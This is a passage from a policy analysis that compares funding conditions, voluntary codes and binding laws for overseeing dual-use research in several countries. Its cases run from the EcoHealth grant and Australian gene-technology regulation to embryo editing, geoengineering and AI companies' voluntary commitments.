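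The most serious failure involved a safety condition on EcoHealth's work. In 2016 NIH's infectious-disease institute asked EcoHealth whether the work fell under the 2014 funding pause. The institute accepted that the work did not, but required EcoHealth to stop and report if any of its hybrid viruses grew more than ten times as much as the parent strain. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) records that NIH accidentally left this condition out of the 2017 award notice. NIH restored it in 2018, but the new wording required EcoHealth to report immediately and no longer required it to stop automatically.

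EcoHealth's progress report for the year to May 2019 was due that September, but NIH did not receive it until August 2021 and failed to follow up for nearly two years. NIH concluded that the report described an experiment that EcoHealth should have reported immediately. EcoHealth denied that the virus had shown enhanced growth, and said its previous annual report had already described the same experiment. NIH's experts thought the two reports probably described different experiments.

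The Wuhan laboratory's notebooks might have settled the question. NIH asked EcoHealth for them in November 2021 and January 2022. EcoHealth had no copies and forwarded the requests to Wuhan, but NIH had received nothing by October 2024. The subaward agreement lacked a required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records. The inspector general found that the institute had cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years but stopped after the COVID-19 outbreak. The clause might have strengthened NIH's legal position, but American officials would still have had trouble enforcing it in China.

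The penalties were heavy but slow:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | NIH terminated the grant without following all the required procedures |
| July 2020 | NIH reinstated the grant and immediately suspended it |
| August 2022 | NIH ended the Wuhan subaward |
| September 2023 | HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years |
| May 2024 | HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding |
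| January 2025 | HHS barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years |

The debarment, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept* (2025), came more than five years after the missed deadline. EcoHealth said it had repaid the $89,171 in improper spending that the auditors identified.

The ban probably hurt EcoHealth more than the Wuhan institute, because EcoHealth relied heavily on government grants and contracts. The institute had received only part of the $1.8 million that EcoHealth passed on, and the ban did not stop it from doing the same research with Chinese money. Losing American funding is a much weaker threat to a laboratory that another government also funds.

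In May 2025 NIH announced that it would replace foreign subawards with a structure that links foreign laboratories directly to NIH. This should make responsibility clearer, but it does not guarantee good monitoring. *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required*, an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that NIH had not received about three quarters of the required audit reports for foreign organisations with NIH grants. NIH gave about $257 million to 224 foreign recipients in the 2022 fiscal year.

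### The appeal against mirror life

Officials argued over the H5N1 and EcoHealth experiments after scientists had done them, but scientists have tried to agree on a limit for mirror life research before anyone can cross it.

Many biological molecules have two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise or digest a mirror bacterium, so one that escaped could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

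In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*. They asked that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts to create them. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which could lead to longer-lasting drugs. The group included scientists working in China and Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her work towards a mirror cell. UNESCO's bioethics committee later recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

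The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 gave the appeal some force by including the creation of mirror organisms among the outcomes that can make research count as dangerous gain-of-function research. It came 19 months after the appeal, although officials were already rewriting the policy for other reasons. A company, a foundation or a foreign government could still pay for the work. The policy's funding ban also does not cover purely computational design, unless it involves a foreign organisation or person that officials have listed as a concern.

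The appeal came early enough to prevent the experiment, unlike the NSABB's review in 2011. But most signatories gave up little, because a mirror bacterium was probably still many years away and few people were trying to make one. The harder test will come if researchers can make most of the parts and have good medical reasons to continue, because a single group that disagreed with the appeal could then go ahead.

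### International guidelines

Two international documents set out voluntary common standards for dual-use research. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, developed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines in 2021. The guidelines contain ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a broader framework for governments, funders, institutions and publishers.

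The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the Tianjin guidelines, so they have wide support among national academies. The endorsement is weak evidence of adoption, because an academy can endorse a principle without any laboratory changing its work. Better evidence would be funders requiring the guidelines, or institutions changing or refusing projects because of them. The July 2026 American policy mentions neither document.

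The WHO's earlier record is also discouraging. Smith and Kamradt-Scott found that the WHO's 2010 guidance described an important leadership role for the organisation but left oversight to individual countries. They concluded that the WHO had followed its member states and lacked the resources and will to govern research. The 2022 framework is more detailed, but the WHO still has no power to inspect or penalise a laboratory.

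The Netherlands had a biosecurity code of conduct from 2007, and Fouchier sat on its advisory board. Van der Bruggen, who helped to develop the code, told The Trench that Fouchier used it when he began the H5N1 project in Rotterdam and was convinced that his research was compatible with it. In van der Bruggen's view, a code should make people think about the issues but can't determine whether a particular experiment is acceptable. The Dutch science academy wanted a permanent commission to help scientists with such questions, but the government declined in 2014 because it thought its own offices had enough expertise.

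### The July 2026 limits on foreign research

The U.S. Government policy is stricter about research abroad. It bans federal funding for life-science research in a "country of concern" and for research anywhere outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. The May 2025 executive order gave China as an example of a country of concern. Officials had until November 17, 2026, to publish the list of entities.

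Research in foreign countries with inadequate oversight can receive federal money, but only after the funding agency assesses the threat and the institution's ability to manage it. The head of the agency decides which countries this covers, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of American biology societies.

NIH's experience with the Wuhan laboratory illustrates the case for a ban. NIH set a safety condition, could not establish whether the laboratory had broken it, and took years to impose penalties. A funder that can't inspect a laboratory or read its notebooks has little basis for claiming the work is safe. A ban at least keeps American taxpayers from paying for the work, and officials can enforce it without foreign cooperation.

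The Dutch experience supports the opposite argument, that funding brings influence. American inspectors came to Rotterdam because of American funding. In 2015 the Dutch government told parliament that American-funded flu projects could continue only if they met new American safety requirements, while Dutch-funded work would not stop (Tweede Kamer). Without American funding, those requirements would have had no force in Dutch laboratories. Even in the Wuhan case, NIH learned of the disputed experiment only because the grant required a progress report.

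Which effect is larger depends on how well the conditions worked and how many projects find other money. Suppose ten equally risky foreign projects lose American funding, and that its conditions had cut the risk of each by 30%. The ten together then carried as much risk as seven projects without conditions. If no other funder imposes similar safeguards, the ban lowers the total risk only if fewer than seven projects continue. If the conditions had cut risk by 60%, fewer than four could continue. If they had cut it by just 5%, the ban would help unless all ten continued. (These figures are invented, and they leave out the benefits of the research.)

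By this reasoning, a ban makes most sense where American officials have little access to a laboratory that depends on American funding. By 2021, officials had little access to the laboratory in Wuhan, but it probably did not depend on American money. A ban in such a case changes the risk very little in either direction, and the main losses are reports and contacts with foreign scientists. Where inspectors can visit, as in Rotterdam, keeping the funding and its conditions seems better. The policy broadly follows this distinction by assessing projects case by case outside the countries and entities of concern.

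But the ban is much broader than the Wuhan case justifies. It covers all life-science research in a country of concern, including work on crops or cancer that could not plausibly cause an outbreak. A narrower ban on risky pathogen research would have dealt with the problem the auditors found and left American scientists with more colleagues abroad who might tell them about a new disease or an accident.

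## Comparing countries: laws that cover every laboratory

American policy influences foreign laboratories mainly through money. Several countries have instead passed laws that bind every laboratory on their territory, including private ones. Australia and Britain are the most useful cases, because both began with advisory committees much like the RAC and later handed the work to a regulator. They are the closest thing to a natural experiment on this subject, though a rough one because each country changed for its own reasons.

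### Australia's voluntary committee

Scientific committees oversaw genetic engineering in Australia from 1975. The last, from 1987, was the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee (GMAC). Organisations chose whether to send it their plans, and it recommended ways to manage the risks. It had little ability to check what happened next and no legal basis for penalties, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1*, which introduces a Senate committee's report on the bill that replaced this system. About the worst GMAC could do was publish an offender's name, as a Japanese study, *豪州における遺伝子組換え体諸規制見直しの動向* (渡部), notes.

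A parliamentary committee recommended a law in 1992, but the federal and state governments could not agree on one and gave up in 1995. They began again in 1997, without a disaster to prompt them. The Senate committee named public and industry expectations as a major reason for the change. Officials thought many people did not trust companies to judge their own risks, and this distrust could make genetically modified products harder to sell. Some companies therefore had a commercial interest in regulation, as the larger DNA suppliers do now.

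GMAC's record of breaches looked good while it relied on companies to report themselves. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 6*, a later part of the same report, says that up to May 1999 GMAC had learned of only 13 breaches of its guidelines and seven other incidents, mostly from the organisations responsible. It adds that "one can only speculate as to the extent of other breaches".

In May 1999 the government set up an interim regulator, which began spot checks of field trials but still had no legal powers. Its first big case began in March 2000, when Leila Huebner, a member of the public, wrote a letter saying that a trial of modified canola near Mount Gambier, in South Australia, had no buffer of ordinary canola around it. The trial belonged to the company Aventis, which had as many as 83 sites in the two projects concerned.

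The investigation took four months. Officials could propose deadlines but not enforce them, and could see documents only if Aventis agreed. They asked the company to answer in a statutory declaration, because that was as much rigour as a voluntary system allowed. They concluded that Aventis had failed to show it had followed five of GMAC's recommendations. GMAC advised that this posed no added risk to people but may have made it easier for the modified canola to spread its genes. Aventis disputed two of the findings and called the rest minor or technical. It also argued that nobody could "breach" a recommendation, especially one with unclear wording. This was a reasonable point about the language, and it shows how hard it is to enforce advice after the fact.

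In February 2001 inspectors visited 57 canola sites in Tasmania. They found flowering or mature plants that the companies should already have removed at 18 of 49 Aventis sites and three of eight Monsanto sites (37% overall), according to SeedQuest's *Minister condemns gene tech breaches* (2001), a copy of the health minister's press release. This one round of inspections found more breaches than GMAC had heard of in its history up to 1999.

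These visits took place before the new law was in force, so we can't credit its penalties with the improvement in detection. The government had begun sending inspectors, and an advisory system with a budget for inspections might have found the same plants if the companies had let the inspectors in. The results also weaken the idea that the threat of a law is enough to make companies careful, because Parliament had passed the Gene Technology Act two months earlier and both companies knew it was coming.

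### What the Gene Technology Act requires

The Act took effect in June 2001. It covers universities, companies and government laboratories alike, and the regulator's powers do not depend on who pays for the work. The amount of scrutiny depends on the risk:

- **Exempt work** needs no licence, provided that nobody releases the organism into the environment.
- **Notifiable low-risk work** needs no licence either. The institution's own biosafety committee must confirm that the project belongs in this category, and the institution tells the regulator once a year.
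- **Riskier contained work** needs a licence. The regulator must first write a risk assessment and a plan for managing the risks, and has 90 working days to decide.
- **Release into the environment**, such as a crop trial, also needs a licence and wider consultation. The time limit is 150 to 255 working days.

Most projects fall into the lower-risk categories. In June 2025 Australia had 3,077 active low-risk projects and 172 licences for contained work. It has therefore kept a great deal of self-governance, but the law determines which projects institutions may review themselves.

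It has also kept expert advice. A technical committee met seven times in 2024–25, and the regulator must consult it before allowing any release into the environment. The law also adopted some of GMAC's judgments. It defines a genetically modified organism broadly so that new techniques would not make the definition obsolete. Regulations then exempt organisms that officials never meant to cover, including some that the voluntary system had excluded since the late 1970s, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2001).

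Under the version of the Act published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2016), someone who knowingly or recklessly breaks a licence condition faces up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 500 penalty units. The maximum rises to five years or 2,000 units if the offence causes or is likely to cause significant damage, and the offender intended this or was reckless about it. Breaches that prosecutors can prove without showing intent carry smaller fines. Each day of a continuing offence counts as a separate offence.

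A penalty unit was worth A$180 in 2016, so the basic fine came to A$90,000. That fine alone would not deter a laboratory that expected to gain $2 million from an experiment, as in the earlier example. The prospect of prison, or of losing a licence that all its other work depends on, is probably a much stronger deterrent.

### One year of Australian licences and breaches

The regulator must report to Parliament every year. The table gives the main figures from the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Operations of the Gene Technology Regulator Annual Report 2024–25* (2025).

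| Measure | July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|
| New licences | 44 (32 for contained work, 12 for releases) |
| Certified laboratories and other facilities | 2,309 at the end of the year |
| Facilities inspected | 128, including eight with high-level containment |
| Facilities with faults | 18, with 87 faults between them |
| Licences with findings of non-compliance | 9 |
| Reports of possible non-compliance assessed | 98 |
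| Formal investigations | 0 |

The law covers private work in practice as well as on paper. Companies received seven of the 12 new licences for releases and have received 52% of all such licences since 2001.

Since 2001 the regulator has approved 773 licences of the two main kinds and refused or declined to consider only ten applications. It might be too lenient, but applicants withdrew another 138 applications, some perhaps because they expected a refusal, and the regulator can attach conditions instead of refusing. The figures do suggest that a licensing law would not stop a large share of research. They don't show how many scientists avoided an experiment, or took it abroad, because they did not want to apply.

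Most of the 87 faults concerned work practices or the structure of the building. Inspectors visited about 5.5% of certified facilities during the year. At that rate they would visit an average facility once in 18 years, although riskier ones can expect more frequent visits. The regulator therefore still depends heavily on institutions to report their own mistakes, as GMAC did.

Institutions do seem to report their own breaches. The national science agency, CSIRO, told the regulator that it had moved freezers of modified henipaviruses, a group that includes the deadly Nipah virus, between two maximum-containment laboratories without giving the required notice. The regulator found that the move had been safe. The University of Queensland reported that untrained people had handled modified organisms from a project on paralysis tick toxins. The university had also stored some of the material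 outside a certified facility without proper labels and had no record of its disposal.

In both cases the institution changed its procedures, and the regulator took no harsher action. It calls this approach "cooperative compliance", which resembles the persuasion-first method that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Unlike GMAC, the regulator can do more if an institution ignores it, although a critic could say the two methods are similar because a reminder carries no penalty. When Monsanto reported eight flowering canola plants at an old trial site, for example, the regulator ordered more frequent checks and allowed only senior staff it had approved to carry them out. Inspectors had found the same kind of lapse in Tasmania in 2001.

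Under the regulator's rules, a finding of non-compliance is included in the official count of breaches only if an investigation proves it. The regulator opened no investigations that year, so none of its findings could be counted, however serious they were.

Changing the law is slow. The government consulted the public on amendments to the Act in late 2024 and on new regulations until May 2026. Ministers then still had to endorse the final bill before it could go to Parliament, according to the National Gene Technology Scheme's *Proposed amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001*. American officials replaced their funding policies faster, but those policies were also easier to withdraw.

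### A safety law with little to say about misuse

The Act requires the regulator to consider risks to people's health and safety and to the environment. In practice, the regulator asks whether an organism could escape or do harm where it is used. The Act is poorly suited to deciding whether a result would be dangerous to publish.

This problem arose in Australia just before the law took effect. In early 2001, scientists there published an experiment that had unexpectedly produced a more virulent mousepox virus. Smith and Kamradt-Scott note that the paper came out without a prior review of its risks. A licence might have made the laboratory plan for an accident, but it would not necessarily have led anyone to foresee the result or review the paper.

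Australia later dealt with misuse through separate laws. The National Health Security Act 2007 controls who can hold certain dangerous agents, and a 2012 law controls exports of sensitive technology. Neither required a general review of whether a dual-use experiment should go ahead. In 2014 the country's main medical research funder planned to leave that question to scientists and their institutions. Smith and Kamradt-Scott thought this was a mistake. They wanted Australia to attach conditions to research funding, as the United States did, which would be easier in Australia because most research money there comes from the government. Although Australia had one of the broadest statutes on genetic engineering, its system for dual-use review was weaker, at least on paper, than the American one.

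### Britain's existing safety law

Britain moved from advice to law much faster. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which included scientists, trade unionists and public representatives, began work in 1976. By 1978, regulations required anyone planning genetic engineering to notify both the group and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator. In 1984 the government replaced the group with a committee that advised HSE.

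British ministers could act quickly because they did not need a new statute. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already covered every employer, public or private, and allowed ministers to add rules for particular hazards. The United States had no comparable law that officials were willing to use, and Congress did not pass a new one. These differences in existing law probably explain the countries' different results better than any difference in how worried their scientists were.

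Britain's current rules, from 2014, require an employer to notify HSE before first using a building for genetic modification. Work falls into four classes by risk, and the two riskiest need HSE's consent. Inspectors can order improvements, stop work at once or prosecute. HSE prosecuted Imperial College London, which a court fined in 2001 over safety failings in a project to combine parts of the hepatitis C and dengue viruses. Releases into the environment come under a different law, the Environmental Protection Act 1990, whose *Part VI Genetically Modified Organisms* allows up to five years in prison for some offences.

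Like the Australian Act, these are mainly safety laws. Separate anti-terrorism legislation requires laboratories to tell the government if they hold certain pathogens and lets the police demand better security. If an experiment's results could help someone build a weapon, neither kind of law requires the scientist to justify it for that reason.

### The escape from Pirbright

The worst known failure under the British system came in August 2007, when foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a farm in Surrey. The disease is harmless to most people but devastating to cattle, sheep and pigs. The strain dated from the 1960s and no longer circulated in animals. The government-funded Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine company Merial were both using it at a site they shared in Pirbright, a few miles from the farm.

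HSE investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from the site's old drains into the soil, and that lorries working there had carried contaminated mud onto local roads. The virus infected eight farms. An official inquiry led by Iain Anderson put the cost at £47 million for the government and £100 million for the livestock industry.

Both laboratories had the government licences they needed to work with the virus, and inspectors had visited. A review led by the biologist Brian Spratt found that the institute, the company and the environment department had known for years that the drains needed replacing, but had not agreed on who would pay.

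The environment department, Defra, issued the licences and inspected the site but was also a major customer of the institute, so it had the same kind of conflict of interest as NIH. A statute removes such a conflict only if it assigns oversight to another body. After another review, the government moved the inspections to HSE.

Pirbright is strong evidence that a licence does not guarantee safety, but it gives little reason to think the laboratories would have been as safe without one. The law did help investigators trace the source within weeks, because the government knew which laboratories held the virus. This would have been much harder if a private laboratory had been free to keep the virus without telling anyone.

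### Canada, Israel and Denmark

Three other countries have laws that deal more directly with misuse. Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, passed in 2009 and fully in force since December 2015, requires a licence for work with all but the least dangerous human pathogens. Applicants who plan to do research must explain how their institution will manage safety and security. People who handle the most sensitive agents need a security clearance.

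Israel's 2008 law on research into disease agents grew out of a report on bioterrorism. Institutions need official approval to hold or study listed agents, and a national council supervises the system. Under Denmark's law, also passed in 2008, the Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness licenses and inspects both companies and public laboratories that hold agents or equipment suitable for biological weapons.

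| Country | Whom the main law binds | What triggers it | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Everyone | Genetic modification | In separate laws on listed agents and exports |
| Britain | Everyone | Genetic modification or dangerous pathogens | In a separate law on security |
| Canada | Everyone | Most human pathogens and toxins | Covered, mainly through security plans and clearances |
| Israel | Everyone | Listed agents | The main purpose |
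| Denmark | Everyone | Listed agents and related equipment | The main purpose |
| United States | Everyone | Select agents only | Covered, mainly through background checks and security |

Even these laws mostly control who has a pathogen, and they are less suited to the harder question of which experiments are worth doing. The University of Alberta team had completed its horsepox synthesis by late 2016, when the Canadian Act had been fully in force for less than a year. The Act covers every laboratory, but it did not produce an independent review of the project's dual-use risks. Horsepox was not known to be a serious danger to people, and the main worry was that the method might help someone make smallpox.

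### Germany's committees

Germany had the same choice in 2014 and kept self-governance. The German Ethics Council wanted a national law, but the German Research Foundation and the National Academy of Sciences instead issued their own recommendations and set up a Joint Committee to help institutions follow them.

The plan relies on local committees that advise scientists on security-relevant research. By the early 2020s, more than 100 German institutions had set up such a committee or named a contact person. That is good coverage for a voluntary scheme, but it doesn't show how many risky projects reach a committee. A committee hears of a project mainly when a scientist decides to raise it, so a short list of cases could mean that there is little dangerous research or that few scientists ask for advice. Similarly, until inspectors went to Tasmania, GMAC's 13 reported breaches could have meant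 that breaches were rare or that few were reported.

The recommendations also suggested using research ethics committees, whose legal authority depends on the type of research. Salloch explains that a German drug trial can't start without a favourable vote from one of these committees. For other medical research, the same committee only gives advice. Its usual members include a judge, an ethicist and at least three people with clinical training, so giving it a veto over dual-use research wouldn't supply the expertise it lacks.

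However, Germany's Genetic Engineering Act has covered public and private laboratories since 1990, and scientists there need a permit to work with many human pathogens. The research bodies were defending self-governance of misuse in addition to binding safety rules. A company in Germany is therefore subject to more law than an American company that takes no federal money and holds no select agents. This matters when people cite Germany as a success for self-governance.

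### What the select agent rules cost

The select agent programme also binds private American laboratories, and its record is evidence on both the burdens and the limits of legal force. Beyond registration and background checks, laboratories face regular inspections and must report any release, loss or theft. For the most dangerous agents, employers must also watch for signs that staff might misuse them (Haines and Gronvall, 2023, *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*).

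Many scientists feared that these rules would drive people out of the field. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues tested this in 2010 by counting papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the tighter rules of 2001 and 2002. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover. The number of anthrax and Ebola papers and authors grew after 2002, and more institutions worked together. But authors left anthrax and Ebola research faster than they left *Klebsiella* research, and the number of papers per million dollars of federal funding fell by a factor of two to five.

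The rules probably caused some of this large loss, because security, paperwork and vetting all take time and money, but they are unlikely to have caused all of it. Federal spending on biodefence rose enormously after the anthrax letters of 2001. Much of the money went into new laboratories and newcomers to the field, and some went into developing vaccines and drugs, which produces few papers. When funding grows that fast, output per dollar tends to fall even without new rules. The growth in funding also makes the rise in papers less reassuring, since there might have been many more without the rules.

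### The live anthrax shipments from Dugway

In May 2015 a private company in Maryland found live anthrax bacteria in a sample that was supposed to contain only dead ones. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah that used radiation to kill the bacteria before sending them to laboratories developing detection equipment. The Government Accountability Office later reported that Dugway had made 575 shipments containing live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world from 2004 to 2015. Nobody is known to have become ill.

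Dugway was registered with the programme and subject to its inspections throughout. The inspectors missed the problem partly because the rules do not count killed anthrax as a select agent, so the programme no longer covered a batch once Dugway had declared it dead. The programme therefore depended on Dugway's own method of killing the bacteria and its own test of whether this had worked.

The June 2014 anthrax exposure at the CDC had been a clear warning, because it had the same cause. Staff had used a method that nobody had validated for anthrax and then moved the samples to a laboratory with less protection. Earlier that year, another CDC laboratory had accidentally mixed a dangerous bird flu virus into a milder one and sent the mixture to the agriculture department. Nobody there was infected, because they happened to be working at a higher level of containment than the milder virus required.

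All three failures happened in government laboratories, and CDC helps to run the select agent programme. These failures are a reason to doubt that public laboratories are safer than private ones, or that a regulator will be as strict with its own colleagues as with others. A private company discovered the Dugway error by testing what it received.

After the 2014 accidents, two federal panels recommended 33 improvements. Haines and Gronvall checked public records up to 2022 and found that officials had ignored six of them and only partly carried out another 11. The rules on killing pathogens had improved, but there was still no research programme to find out which safety methods work, and no system for laboratories to report near misses without fear of punishment. Although the government had legal power over laboratories, it fully carried out only 16 of its own experts' 33 recommendations.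 That share is hardly better than the NSABB's record, even though the panels' recommendations were narrower and some should have been easier to carry out.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Accident counts from these countries are not comparable because each country counts something different. Australia licenses work according to whether someone has modified the organism, so the Gene Technology Act covers a modified canola plant but may not cover an unmodified sample of a lethal virus. Canada regulates pathogens whether or not anyone has modified them, and the select agent programme regulates only the agents on its list. The Australian figures on flowering canola are good evidence of how companies treat rules, but they are little help in estimating the risk of a pandemic.

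Laws also make laboratories report more. American laboratories filed 193 reports of select agent releases in 2018. Haines and Gronvall note that many of these reports are less alarming than they sound, because a laboratory must file one even if someone drops a vial in a sealed room while everyone is wearing protective equipment. No equivalent figure exists for private American laboratories that work with other pathogens.

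Reported accidents can rise even when a law makes laboratories safer. Suppose, using invented figures, that laboratories have 100 accidents a year under a voluntary system and report 10% of them. A new law then cuts accidents to 60 and raises reporting to 80%. The official count would rise from 10 to 48, making laboratories seem almost five times as dangerous even though the law had prevented 40 accidents a year. The senators who examined the Australian bill wanted the new regulator to publish breaches of licence conditions every quarter, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 4*. That was good for accountability, but the new system would look worse than the old one unless readers knew how little GMAC had been able to see.

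Counting only serious escapes, which are harder to hide, would avoid much of this problem, but there are too few of them to compare countries reliably. Suppose they happen once in 50 years in a country that relies on advice and once in 100 years in a country with a law. Over 20 years, we would expect two escapes across five countries that rely on advice and one across five countries with a law. Chance could easily reverse that result, and one extra escape like the one at Pirbright would make the countries with laws look no better.

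The most informative comparison may be within a single country, between laboratories that a binding rule covers and laboratories that it doesn't. Inspectors could visit a random sample of both and check the same few practices at each, such as whether staff had tested their method for killing a pathogen. The Tasmanian inspections did something similar for field trials, at 57 sites in a single month. American officials would need the owners' permission to inspect most private laboratories, and those that refused might well be the ones with the worst practices.

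## AI, embryo editing and solar geoengineering

Public money pays for most American research on pathogens, so funding conditions cover much of that research. Embryo editing, solar geoengineering and artificial intelligence (AI) depend much more on private money, so they are harder to oversee without legal powers.

### Embryo research in Britain and the United States

Scientists in Britain need a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to do research on human embryos, whoever funds the work. Doing this research without a licence is a crime, and nobody may keep an embryo growing in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

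These rules come from a 1990 Act of Parliament, but the medical profession tried a voluntary version first. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which visited clinics and approved research projects but had no legal power to stop them. By 1989 it had renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority while it waited for a law. As in Australia, the regulator took over an arrangement that a voluntary body had already tested.

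The HFEA does allow contentious research. In February 2016 it licensed Kathy Niakan's group at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit genes in donated embryos, to learn how embryos develop in their first week. The group was not allowed to implant the embryos.

In the United States, the main federal limit is on funding. The Dickey-Wicker amendment, which Congress has added to the health department's yearly funding law since 1996, bars the department from paying for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Some states have their own restrictions, but no federal law stops a privately funded laboratory from doing this research. In 2017 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group at Oregon Health & Science University published an experiment in which it edited dozens of embryos without federal money.

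This is an awkward precedent for the July 2026 ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research, which also leaves privately funded work legal.

Congress does restrict private clinics through the FDA, though. Since December 2015, another yearly clause has prevented the agency from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Such a trial needs the FDA's permission whoever pays for it, so the clause is effectively a ban. It lapses if Congress doesn't renew it, and in 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it before the full committee put it back.

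Nobody is known to have been born from an edited embryo in Britain or the United States, so we can't use that outcome to judge which system works better. The clearest difference is that the HFEA has a list of every licensed project in Britain, while no American agency has an equivalent.

### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, because there were safer ways to protect the girls from HIV and because the girls could pass any editing mistakes to their own children. A third edited child was born in 2019.

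Several weaker forms of oversight had failed by then. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy but carried no penalties. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 had called such attempts irresponsible. Investigators in Guangdong province said that He Jiankui had raised the money himself, evaded supervision and used a forged ethics approval. A few American scientists knew of his plans, and some later said they had advised him against them, but none alerted the public.

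In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. As with Martin Cline's experiments in 1980, the punishment came too late to protect the patients. Since March 2021 China's criminal code has specifically banned implanting an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. The ban applies to companies and private clinics as well as universities.

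It doesn't apply outside China, and money for embryo editing can easily move between countries. In 2025 at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, said they wanted to develop the technique. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would not go ahead unless its research showed that editing was safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had looked at working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. Earlier that year, three professional and industry groups in gene and cell therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium on editing embryos for pregnancy. Their call has no legal force, and companies founded to edit embryos for pregnancy have an obvious reason to disagree with it.

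### Solar geoengineering with and without advisers

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, usually with particles released high in the atmosphere. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. The amount was far too small to affect the climate. No law required an outside review of whether the experiment was a good idea, but Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019.

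The team planned its first flight for the summer of 2021 in northern Sweden, to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them. In March 2021 the committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had talked to the Swedish public, and the team agreed. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was going to launch the balloon, withdrew at about the same time, so the flight would probably have been called off even without the committee's recommendation. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without any flight having taken place.

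By then a start-up called Make Sunsets had released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without any advisory committee. It launched the first balloons in 2022 and sold "cooling credits", initially at $10 a gram, to pay for more. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, and the company moved its launches to the United States, where a 1971 law requires anyone who tries to modify the weather to notify the government. The maximum fine for failing to do so is $10,000, the opening price of one kilogram of credits.

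Stardust, an American-Israeli company, is a more serious competitor. In October 2025 it raised $60 million to develop its own reflective particle, whose composition it had not disclosed at the time. Stardust says it would deploy the particles only for governments. It had also hired Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations climate official, who advised it to work openly. But Stardust hopes to sell a patented particle, which gives it a reason for secrecy that Harvard's scientists did not have.

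The committee therefore restrained the group that was already most willing to listen. This is the problem of the one mistaken laboratory in ten, although the danger is smaller than with a pathogen. Cooling the planet would take a large fleet of aircraft flying for years, so governments would have time to notice and intervene. Some have started to intervene. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024 and Florida in 2025, and the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from Make Sunsets in April 2025. The state bans also apply to careful university experiments, which suggests that governments may ban a field that lacks credible oversight rather than regulate it.

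### AI companies' advisory boards

In March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to a council that would advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, the president of a conservative think tank, and Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had ever met.

The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, did better for a while. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school massacre in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon put the project on hold.

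The resignations apparently achieved what the vote had not, because they publicly embarrassed the company. But a board can use this method only once. Both boards also collapsed in public, and we hear much less about boards that work quietly or that companies quietly ignore.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary promises to the White House. Tech Monitor's *White House secures AI safety commitment* lists security testing before release, sharing information about risks, and labelling AI-generated content among them. Other companies joined later, bringing the total to 16.

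*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies on their eight commitments, using a detailed rubric and only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average of just over half. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 of them scored zero on that commitment.

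These scores measure disclosure as much as behaviour. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get no points, and the vague wording of the promises made it debatable what counted. The study's main criticism was that the scheme itself had no system for monitoring the companies and didn't require them to report. Two years later, outsiders still couldn't tell how far the companies had kept most of their promises.

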